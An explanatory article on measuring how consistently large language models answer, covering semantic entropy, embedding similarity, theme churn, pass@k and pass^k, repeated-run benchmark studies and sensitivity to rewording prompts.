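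The original method needs the probability the model assigned to each text, which companies don't always disclose. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a discrete version that applies the entropy formula given earlier to the fraction of runs in each group of answers with the same meaning. They found that it performed about as well. They sampled ten answers per question and used GPT-3.5 to judge which answers implied each other. To save work, their program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches.

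Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts, using 21 short biographies by GPT-4. Two biographies of the same person can differ because one starts with family and the other with career, so comparing whole paragraphs would exaggerate the disagreement. They therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

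The difficult step is deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some runs gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and rated the model as uncertain. The answers agree for someone who only wants the year, but a contract lawyer might need the day, so no general rule can settle whether answers match without taking into account what they are for.

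Later work has concentrated on how answers are grouped. *Position* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is a form of clustering, and that its scores depend on how good the clusters are. If the program splits answers with the same meaning into several groups, the model looks more uncertain than it is. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that this happens when answers differ in length. They took pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Models that judge implication gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means the answers have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues had reported that 93% to 96% of grouping decisions were correct in a check of 300 answers by hand. The two results are compatible because Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs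 of very unequal length, but a chatbot that is terse in one run and wordy in the next will produce such pairs.

Their solution was to train a comparison model on a language model's own answers. Two correct answers to the same question must agree, and a correct answer can't agree with an incorrect one, so marking each answer right or wrong provides examples of agreement and disagreement without anyone comparing meanings. The comparison model also processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair. In separate work on the counts, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed that the discrete version underestimates the true entropy at practical numbers of runs and offered a correction.

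Measures of agreement don't detect a mistake that all the answers share. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics question for which semantic entropy is low because the sampled answers agree on a wrong result. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for errors that change from run to run.

### Why similar wording is not agreement

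A way to compare texts that takes less computation is to turn each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and measure the angle between the two lists. The cosine of that angle, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. It is a good measure of whether two texts cover the same topic, but two answers to the same question nearly always do, so a high score is weak evidence that they agree.

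Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. The original and altered versions contradicted each other, yet their average cosine similarity was 0.91. In technical subjects, the key fact may be a single character. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D, a different mutation.

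Embeddings can still be useful for grouping. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaced the implication test with clusters of embeddings and lost little performance. Unlike an average similarity, a clustering program groups the answers closest to one another, so it may separate "Paris" from "Madrid" even when both pairs score above 0.9.

An extraction study shows how hard such averages are to interpret. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave DeepSeek-V3 a published paper about a simulation of shop staff and asked 44 questions about how its authors had used data. They ran the same prompt eight times, each in a fresh conversation, and computed the cosine similarity for all 28 pairs of runs. The average was 0.664, and it varied greatly with the type of question:

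| Type of question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Factual (the paper's publication details) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive (what data the authors used) | 0.750 |
| Evaluative (how good the reporting was) | 0.586 |
| Explanatory (why the authors made a choice) | 0.551 |

DeepSeek may have given different reasons for the authors' choices from one answer to the next, or it may have worded the same reasons differently. The score falls in either case, and a reason of up to 100 words can be phrased in many more ways than a publication date. Siebers and Frantz warn that a value below 0.6 indicates dispersed texts, "not necessarily disagreement".

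Siebers and Frantz compared DeepSeek's answers with a human's answers to the same questions, and found both differences in wording and real disagreements. One question asked why certain data had not been used. Both replied that the question did not apply, the human because the data had been used and DeepSeek because of the answer to the previous question. Siebers and Frantz judged the content to be the same. Another question asked for the purpose of the simulation. The human answered "prediction" and DeepSeek answered "explanation and description". This was a real disagreement, and Siebers and Frantz sided with DeepSeek. To tell such cases apart, someone has to read the answers or break them into claims and compare those. The similarity score is useful mainly for deciding which answers to read first.

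### Answers that are sets

Some questions ask for several items at once, such as the main causes of a fault or the top complaints in a pile of customer messages. Two runs may then agree in part. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measure this with *theme churn*. If one run lists $K_1$ themes, another lists $K_2$, and $M$ of them match, the churn is

$$d = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

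Two sets of five themes with three in common have a churn of 0.4. Identical sets score 0, and sets with nothing in common score 1.

Bagal and colleagues gave eight frontier models the same 100 records of customer feedback and asked each model three questions ten times. The questions asked for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three pain points, and the most wanted features. Among the models that returned enough valid answers, Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, with an average churn of 0.616, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.706. With two lists of five, a churn of 0.616 means fewer than two themes match on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest churn, at 0.877. Qwen 3.7 Plus returned a valid answer in only 14 of 30 runs, which Bagal and colleagues report separately because churn covers only valid answers.

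These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. The program compared embeddings of the theme names and accepted a pair when their similarity was at least 0.82. In a second set of Fable runs on the same 100 records, that threshold gave a churn of 0.552. The same answers gave a churn of 0.357 with a threshold of 0.76 and 0.812 with a threshold of 0.90. A churn score on its own is therefore a poor measure of how unstable a model is. It is more useful for comparing systems under the same threshold.

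One such comparison held up at every threshold. Bagal and colleagues tested an agent that consulted a stored list of themes, with every record already assigned to them. On 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.104 when run as this agent and 0.765 when working from the raw records. Whenever a theme appeared in two of the agent's runs, its count was the same in both. This is unsurprising, because the agent looked up assignments that an earlier process had fixed. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the list might produce different themes, and they did not check whether the stable themes were the right ones.

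### The rule of nine identical answers in ten

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these difficulties, since the answer is a single letter. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM Research Brazil used them in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026) to measure how many questions a model answers the same way when asked repeatedly. They asked every question ten times at each of three temperatures. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and three were medium-sized, with 50 to 80 billion.

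A model counts as "sure" of a question if at least nine of the ten answers are identical. Pinhanez and colleagues report the percentage of questions on which the model is sure and how many of those it gets right. The tester can often stop early, because nine identical answers are enough to count the model as sure, and three answers that all differ from one another are enough to rule that out.

They chose nine matching answers out of ten after calculating the success rate a model would need to meet each standard nearly every time. Six out of ten requires a rate of 0.93, which they thought too lax, and ten out of ten requires more than 0.9999, which they thought excessive. Nine out of ten corresponds to 0.99, so they call the result "0.99-consistency".

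The name promises too much. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time does pass the rule in 99.6% of tests, but less settled models often pass too. If a model gives its favourite answer with probability $p$, the chance that this answer appears at least nine times is

$$p^{10} + 10\,p^9(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.8$, the chance of passing is 0.107 + 0.268, or about 38%. For $p = 0.9$ it is 74%, and even the beam model, which gives its favourite answer with probability 60%, passes about 5% of the time. A question may therefore pass even if the probability of its favourite answer is well below 99%. A tester could cut the pass rate of the 80% model below 5% by requiring fourteen identical answers in fourteen runs, but the 99% model would then fail about 13% of the time.

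These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question:

| Model | Temperature | Questions with nine or ten identical answers | Share of those right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 25% | 93% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
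| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |
| qwen2-5-72b-instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
| qwen2-5-72b-instruct | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |

At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 0.590, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between repetitions, yet it answered just 53% of the questions consistently. The total score is steady because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, it will get about 500 right each time, give or take 16, but which ones it gets right will change. On a test of 3,000 questions, 16 questions are about half a percentage point. So a stable benchmark score doesn't show that a model will answer any single question consistently.

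The medium-sized models were far more consistent, but many of their consistent answers were wrong. At 0.3, llama-3.3-70b was consistent on 98% of questions, with 80% consistently right and 18% consistently wrong. About 19.5% of its answers were wrong overall, so roughly nine in ten of its errors recurred in nearly every run, and repeating the question would not expose them.

The larger models may have appeared more consistent than they are for two reasons. Pinhanez and colleagues note that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. The answer format also left little room for variation. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, the models had to give the letter first and most runs stopped after three tokens, so there was no working that could differ between runs.

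At higher temperatures, the models gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on fewer questions, but on MMLU-Redux those answers were more often right. Raising the temperature makes an answer with a modest lead fall below that threshold, leaving only the most strongly favored answers. For Llama-3-8B, these were right 94% of the time but covered only 11% of the questions, and the model's overall accuracy dropped by 16 points.

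This trade-off does not always hold. Pinhanez and colleagues repeated the experiment on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, one of the best models on this test, showed the same trade-off as before. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 88% to 60%, and the share of those answers that were right rose from 74% to 79%. For BioMistral-7B, a weaker medical model, the share answered consistently fell from 75% to 34%, and the share of those that were right also fell, from 34% to 20%. Its strongest preferences were mostly wrong, so filtering more strictly with a higher temperature kept mostly wrong answers.

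The oldest model on that test, llama1-7b, had an accuracy of 20% at a temperature of 0.3, the same as guessing. It was consistent on 20% of the questions, but essentially none of those answers were right, even though always choosing the same letter would be right about a fifth of the time. This may be because the extraction program kept returning the same unusable string, which would count as ten identical answers.

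## Counting only questions answered correctly every time

Measures of agreement don't show whether the answers are right, but a tester with an answer key can mark every run and count the correct ones. *pass@1* is the average probability that a single run is correct. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. *pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs are correct.

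pass@k became common in tests of programming, where a user can try ten candidate programs and keep whichever works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in their 2024 paper on tau-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent and has to follow a company's rules. Many customers may ask such an agent for the same thing, and the company needs it to get every case right.

### Estimating the measures from a set of runs

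Suppose a tester runs a question n times and c of the runs are correct. To estimate pass^k, the tester considers every possible set of k runs out of the n and finds the fraction in which all k are correct. For pass@k, the tester finds the fraction of sets with no correct run and subtracts it from 1:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

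Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The score for a whole test is the average of its questions' scores.

Ten runs, seven of them correct, form 45 pairs. Both runs are correct in 21 pairs and both are wrong in three, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47, and pass@2 is 42/45, or 0.93. The same runs form 210 sets of four, 35 of which contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 35/210, or 0.17. Only three runs are wrong, so every set of four includes a correct run and pass@4 is 1.

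A simpler method is to raise the success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.7⁴, or 0.24, but this overestimates pass^k on average. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, its true pass^4 is 6.25%. With six runs, the simpler method gives an average estimate of 13%, while counting sets of four gives the true value on average.

### Two models that both score 90%

Imagine two models, each with a pass@1 of 90%. Model A has a 90% chance of being right on each question. Model B is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

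| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 35% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A is the better choice when the user can check answers easily and try again, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. It also suits anyone willing to run each question several times and take the most common answer, since at least three of five runs will be right 99% of the time. Neither method helps with Model B, which gets the same questions wrong on every run.

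Model B is better for a fixed set of jobs that run repeatedly without supervision, such as a monthly calculation on the same type of spreadsheet. Its owner can find out in advance which jobs it fails and give those to a person, whereas Model A could fail at any job in any month.

Someone who asks each question only once will get one wrong answer in ten from either model. Both models also get through a chain of four steps 66% of the time if each step is a different question picked at random. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a pass@1 of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. If the steps are independent and every one must succeed, the model fails more than half of tasks once they reach 17 steps at 96%, or 35 at 98%. This calculation needs only pass@1, whereas pass^k describes repeated attempts at the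 same question.

A pass^k score means little without the value of k. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time has a pass^4 of 96% but a pass^100 of only 37%. As k grows, the score for a test falls towards the share of questions that the model never gets wrong.

### Programming problems

Real models fall between Model A and Model B. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, measured where 16 of them fall. In March and April 2026, they gave each model 100 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and submitted the resulting Python programs to the site's tests. They chose the newest problems available to reduce the chance that the models had seen solutions in training. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed set of instructions and five times with a shorter set, for a total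 of 16,000 attempts across all models.

Zhou and colleagues compared the share of all attempts that passed, which is pass@1, with the share of problems solved in all five attempts, which is pass^5. These are some of the results with the detailed instructions:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2% | 74% | 10.2 |
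| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43% | 9.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32% | 2.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap in the study, 17.8 points. A problem adds the most to the gap, 0.8 points, when the model solves it in four of the five attempts, so at least 23 of the 100 problems were solved in some attempts but not others. The model is still much closer to Model B than to Model A. If it had a 53.8% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved only four or five of them in all five attempts, but it solved 36.

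Qwen-Turbo had the smallest gap because its attempts at nearly every problem were either all correct or all wrong. A small gap doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that failed every attempt would have no gap.

The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one point ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pass@1 but seven points behind on pass^5. With only 100 problems, each pass^5 score has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so a seven-point difference could be luck. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also led on pass^5 with the shorter instructions, solving 47 problems every time to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 33, and there it led on pass@1 too.

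Zhou and colleagues' example of a reversal is less convincing. They report that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini on pass@1 (59.6% to 58.4%) but lost on pass^5 (47.5% to 50%). A score of 47.5% is impossible when counting whole problems out of 100. GPT-4.1 also had the higher pass^5 with the shorter instructions.

They also argue that models with middling accuracy have the largest gaps. This makes mathematical sense, because a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong has little room for mixed results. But accuracy poorly predicts any particular model's gap. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 85.6% of attempts with the shorter instructions and still had a gap of 16.6 points.

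The four reasoning models in the study did not have smaller gaps than the others either, once Zhou and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and o4-mini does not let users set the temperature, which was 0.3 for the other models.

A failed attempt did not always mean a wrong method. About 58% of failures were wrong answers, 27% were programs that exceeded the time limit, and 11% were programs that crashed. A model might fail one attempt in five because it sometimes picks a slow algorithm, even if it understands the problem every time. More explicit instructions about speed might fix that, though both sets of instructions in this study already asked for efficient code.

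### One hundred runs of the same data analysis

Five runs reveal little about any single question. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem will solve it in all five runs only 59% of the time. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran each of 41 questions 100 times. The questions came from statistics and data science courses at the University of Edinburgh, and most of the results are for GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. They collected the answers between March and June 2025, and they do not claim that newer models are as unstable.

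One question asked the model to test whether the average of a set of measurements was 10. The model chose an appropriate test in all 100 runs but got the test statistic or the related figures right in only 72. With c = 72 and n = 100, the formulas give a pass^4 of 26% and a pass@4 of 99.5%. A student who asked the model four times would almost certainly get the right figures at least once, but would have only about a one in four chance of getting them every time.

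Another question asked for a chart of how students rate their courses. The model failed the marking criterion for the axes in all 100 runs because its charts cut off some of the values. When a fault occurs in every run, pass@k and pass^k are both zero for every k, and further attempts would not help.

Ni and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 3, adding marks for finishing the run, getting the right result and producing working code. They do not report pass^k, but they measure instability as the standard deviation of these scores over the 100 runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For preparing data, instability rose from 0 on easy questions to 0.66 on medium and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium questions about charts and 1.00 for hard questions about fitting predictive models.

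They conclude that a single run on the most unstable questions "is close to a coin toss". That is right if 1.00 is the largest standard deviation possible, which occurs when half the runs score 0 and half score 3. If it is only the largest value in their data, the runs may differ much less. Like the measures of agreement, the instability figure does not measure how good the answers were.

Some of the detailed marking criteria, which are separate from that score, also require things the questions don't ask for. One question asked the model to fit a straight line to professors' ratings and write down the equation. The results were right in 92% of runs, but 51% of runs did not discuss the p-value, a measure of statistical significance that the question didn't mention. A tester who counted only runs that met every criterion would find the model very unreliable, partly because of this omission.

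### Why a steady total can hide changing answers

The results in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) look far more reassuring. Scrum is a method for organising software teams' work, and its certification exam tests knowledge of a short official guide. The study gave 993 practice questions to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 in three prompt styles, running the full set five times for each combination of model and prompt style. The best average scores were 92.4% for GPT-5 mini, 97.5% for Gemini and 90.7% for DeepSeek. Total scores in the best and worst of the five runs differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

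But a steady total does not show that the individual answers are stable, as Pinhanez and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B made clear. If a model gets question i right with probability $p_i$, and the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose GPT-5 mini were as unstable as its average score allows, with a 92.4% chance of getting each of the 993 questions right. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 8.4 questions, or 0.84 percentage points, for its total score. The total would vary little between runs, but the model would answer only 67% of the questions correctly in all five runs. If the model instead always got the same 92.4% right, the total would never change and the share right in all five runs would be 92.4%.

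GPT-5 mini's actual standard deviation was 0.58 points with its best-scoring prompt, which included an instruction to base answers on the official guide. About 130 questions, each with an even chance of being answered correctly, would produce that spread. The model would then answer around 86% of all questions correctly in all five runs, six points below its average score. Other mixtures of stable and unstable questions would also fit, and Vilar and colleagues report only the totals, so the true figure is unknown.

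For Gemini 3 Flash, the totals are better evidence of stable answers. With the plainest prompt, their standard deviation was 0.1 points, or about one question out of 993. About four questions that the model had an even chance of answering correctly would produce that much variation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be nearly three times as large, but about 30 such questions would be enough to produce even that.

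Vilar and colleagues also use the steady totals to argue that the models' weaknesses on particular topics are stable. This does not follow, because they measured each topic with only eight questions. If one answer changes in a run, the score for that topic changes by 12.5 points, while the total for all 993 questions changes by 0.1 points.

Some errors recurred across all three models and all three prompts. In one question, the models had to judge whether the Product Backlog, a team's list of planned work, "might" commit to a Product Goal. They answered "true", but the answer key has "false" because the commitment is compulsory.

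Another recurring error may have been a mistake in the answer key. The question asked where a team records the most useful improvements from its review meeting, and every model chose the Sprint Backlog, the plan for the next work period. The answer key lists the Product Backlog, but the official guide allows a team to add such improvements to the next Sprint Backlog, and Vilar and colleagues call the models' choice defensible. A mistake in the key lowers pass^k just as a consistent error by the model does. As models improve, such mistakes can account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

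### Frontier models on elementary questions

The most recent evidence on leading models comes from a test that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail at tasks that most people find simple. The test has 544 questions, 316 of which include an image. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

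The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. The main score is called family pass^4. To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly in all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

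Each model answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. For each question, the pass^k formula gives the fraction of the 15 possible sets of four answers that are entirely correct. Multiplying the fractions for the four questions in a family gives the model's estimated chance of passing that family. This score is strict. If one of the model's 24 answers for a family is wrong, only five of the 15 sets for that question are entirely correct, and the estimated chance drops from 100% to 33%.

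OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models, with 97.8% of single answers right and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 97.3% and 96.8% of single answers right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a family pass^4 of 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7% and the weakest model had 18.6%. The five best models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, so they failed only questions that they could also answer correctly.

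News reports sometimes misread these figures. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. That is the failure rate for families, each of which requires 16 correct answers, but a single answer from GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong only about one time in 45.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were also clustered in a small number of families, and it was almost perfectly dependable on the rest. If every question had a 97.8% chance of being answered correctly, the model would have given 16 correct answers in a row for only 70% of families, but it did so for 92.4%. This is useful to someone who wants to rely on the model, provided they can find out which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

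Many of those questions involve images. Across all the models, visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how reliably these models would answer a written question about a steel beam, which requires no image but much more knowledge. A model might do better than its family score on that question because there is nothing to misperceive, or worse because the solution is longer.

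The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also lowers the scores. They tried each candidate question four times on five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that it would look absurd for a leading model to get the question wrong. A random sample of easy questions would probably produce higher scores, because it would include many that no model ever gets wrong.

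But the filter did not require the questions to be very hard for the models. If each of the five models had a 5% chance of getting a question wrong, 20 answers would include at least one error 64% of the time. The five did not include the newer models at the top of the ranking, so Kelly and colleagues did not select questions for those models' own errors. The older models may still share weaknesses with their successors, so a company whose earlier models made many of the errors might be at a disadvantage.

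Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer, as Rojas notes, so changing that amount could reorder models with similar scores.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. At least three of four human raters correctly answered each original question in the final set, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the five best models. A person with a 90.8% chance of being right each time, and independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. That figure would be higher if people's errors cluster as the models' do, which can't be determined from a single attempt per rater.

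## Testing whether the answer survives rewording

Repeated runs of one prompt show only how a model answers that exact wording. Other users will phrase the same question differently, and a model that gives the same answer ten times to one phrasing may just as consistently give a different answer to another. A tester can check for this by rewording the prompt and comparing the answers.

### What a tester can change

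| Change | Example with the beam question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How far does the middle sag?" becomes "What is the deflection at midspan?" | Stays at 3.33 mm |
| Formatting | The data appear in a list instead of a sentence | Stays at 3.33 mm |
| Order of answer options | 3.33 mm moves from option A to option C | Same value, different letter |
| Irrelevant detail | The prompt mentions that the beam has a coat of green paint | Stays at 3.33 mm |
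| Changed numbers | The beam is 2 metres long instead of 4 | Becomes 0.42 mm |

Only new numbers change the correct value. When the options are reordered, the tester has to compare the values chosen, not the letters, because a model that sticks to 3.33 mm will choose a different letter. Adding irrelevant detail tests whether the model can recognize it as irrelevant. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such additions made scores on mathematics problems vary widely. Some tests combine several kinds of change, as the question families in Humanity's First Exam do.

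A tester can reword the question itself or only the instructions around it, such as "Choose the best option". Many studies change only the instructions, which is easier because one new template works for every question in a test. But when different people ask the same question about a beam, for example, they also describe the beam differently, which gives the model more chances to misread the question.

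### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

Suppose a paraphrase replaces "rests on a support at each end" with "is fixed at each end". An engineer would take the new phrase to mean clamped ends, for which 0.83 mm is the correct answer. A tester who missed the change in meaning would count that correct answer as a sign of instability.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question, with a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone", and used several checks to catch such errors. A program discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since so small a change would hardly test anything. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other. Five people also compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgments matched the automatic checks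 on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and on 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Even at 92.4%, many problems could be affected, because each GSM8K problem had about eight paraphrases. If 7.6% of paraphrases had changed the meaning, and these were scattered at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, strong or weak. Yet GPT-4.1's most common verdict across the wordings of a problem was right 93.6% of the time, close to its 94.0% on the original wordings. A few faulty paraphrases that misled every model would produce this pattern.

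Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, in which GPT-5 had to approve each paraphrase as well. They counted how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the wordings. The stricter filter lowered this rate from 2.7% of problems to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. They conclude that the strictness of the filter doesn't affect their findings. That holds for Llama-3 8B, but bad paraphrases may have caused up to half of the small effect they measured in the GPT-4.1 models.

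### Four wordings with ten runs each

The results below are invented. Each prompt also gives the beam's elastic modulus and second moment of area.

| Wording | Answer in ten runs | Modal share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "A 4 m steel beam rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN at its centre. How far does its middle sag?" | 3.33 mm every time | 1.00 | 100% |
| "How far does the middle of a 4 m steel beam sag if it rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN at its centre?" | 3.33 mm every time | 1.00 | 100% |
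| "Find the midspan deflection of a 4 m steel beam resting on two end supports under a central load of 10 kN." | 0.83 mm every time | 1.00 | 0% |
| "Please work out how much a 4 m steel beam bends in the middle. It rests on a support at each end, with a 10 kN load at its centre." | 2.08 mm every time | 1.00 | 0% |

Every wording is perfectly repeatable, but two of them disagree with the original.

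One measure of prompt sensitivity is the modal share across wordings instead of runs. Here two of the four wordings give the most common answer, so the modal share is 0.50. Another measure compares accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over all the wordings, which are 100% and 50% here. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst wordings is 100 percentage points.

Pooling all 40 answers would hide the effect of the wording. The pool would contain twenty answers of 3.33 mm, ten of 0.83 mm and ten of 2.08 mm, and a model that ignored the wording and answered at random in those proportions would, on average, produce the same pool. More runs of the original wording would reveal the random model's uncertainty, but not the first model's dependence on phrasing. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025)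 therefore scores agreement within a prompt separately from agreement across similar prompts. It borrows the idea from research with human coders, which separately checks whether a person repeats their own classifications and whether different people agree.

A model's total score on a test can vary little between wordings even when the model gets different questions right under each one, just as it can between repeated runs. A tester can detect this by counting the questions the model gets right under every wording, which is the counterpart of pass^k.

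### Large effects on single questions, small effects on the average

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting Science Report 1* that the effects of rewording single questions can cancel out across a set of questions. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and ran each question 100 times in each of four phrasings at a temperature of 0. One phrasing began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

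GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order" on one question, and 63 points less often on another. The ten largest gains from "Please" add up to 3.15 more correct answers on average, and the ten largest losses to 3.99 fewer, so together they lower the average over 198 questions by only 0.4 points. If all twenty differences had gone the same way, the average would have moved by 3.6 points.

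Meincke and colleagues compared the two phrasings by how many questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in a majority. None of the differences was statistically significant. So neither phrasing is better in general, and a user can't know which would help with a given question.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap of 60 points, because the standard error of the difference would be at most 7 points if the runs were independent. At temperature 0, however, the runs differ only because of rounding on the server, so 100 runs made under similar conditions may all favor the same answer. Comparing two sets of 100 runs with "Please", made on different days, would show how large a gap can appear when the wording stays the same.

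Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, using greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA, which asks about subjects where misconceptions are common:

| Model | Right on the original wording | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
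|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

GPT-4.1's average score across the wordings was less than three points below its original score, but the share of questions it got right on every wording was almost 18 points below. On 4.4% of questions, its original answer was right but its most common verdict across the wordings was wrong. The reverse happened on 3.2%, so scoring by the most common verdict lowered its score by 1.2 points.

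For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, these gains and losses cancelled exactly. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% by either count, yet its verdict changed on 23% of questions. Only about 11% of questions changed between correct and not correct. The other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, because Faghih and colleagues counted "not attempted" as a separate verdict. They nevertheless present such rates as a sign that models alternate between correct and incorrect answers.

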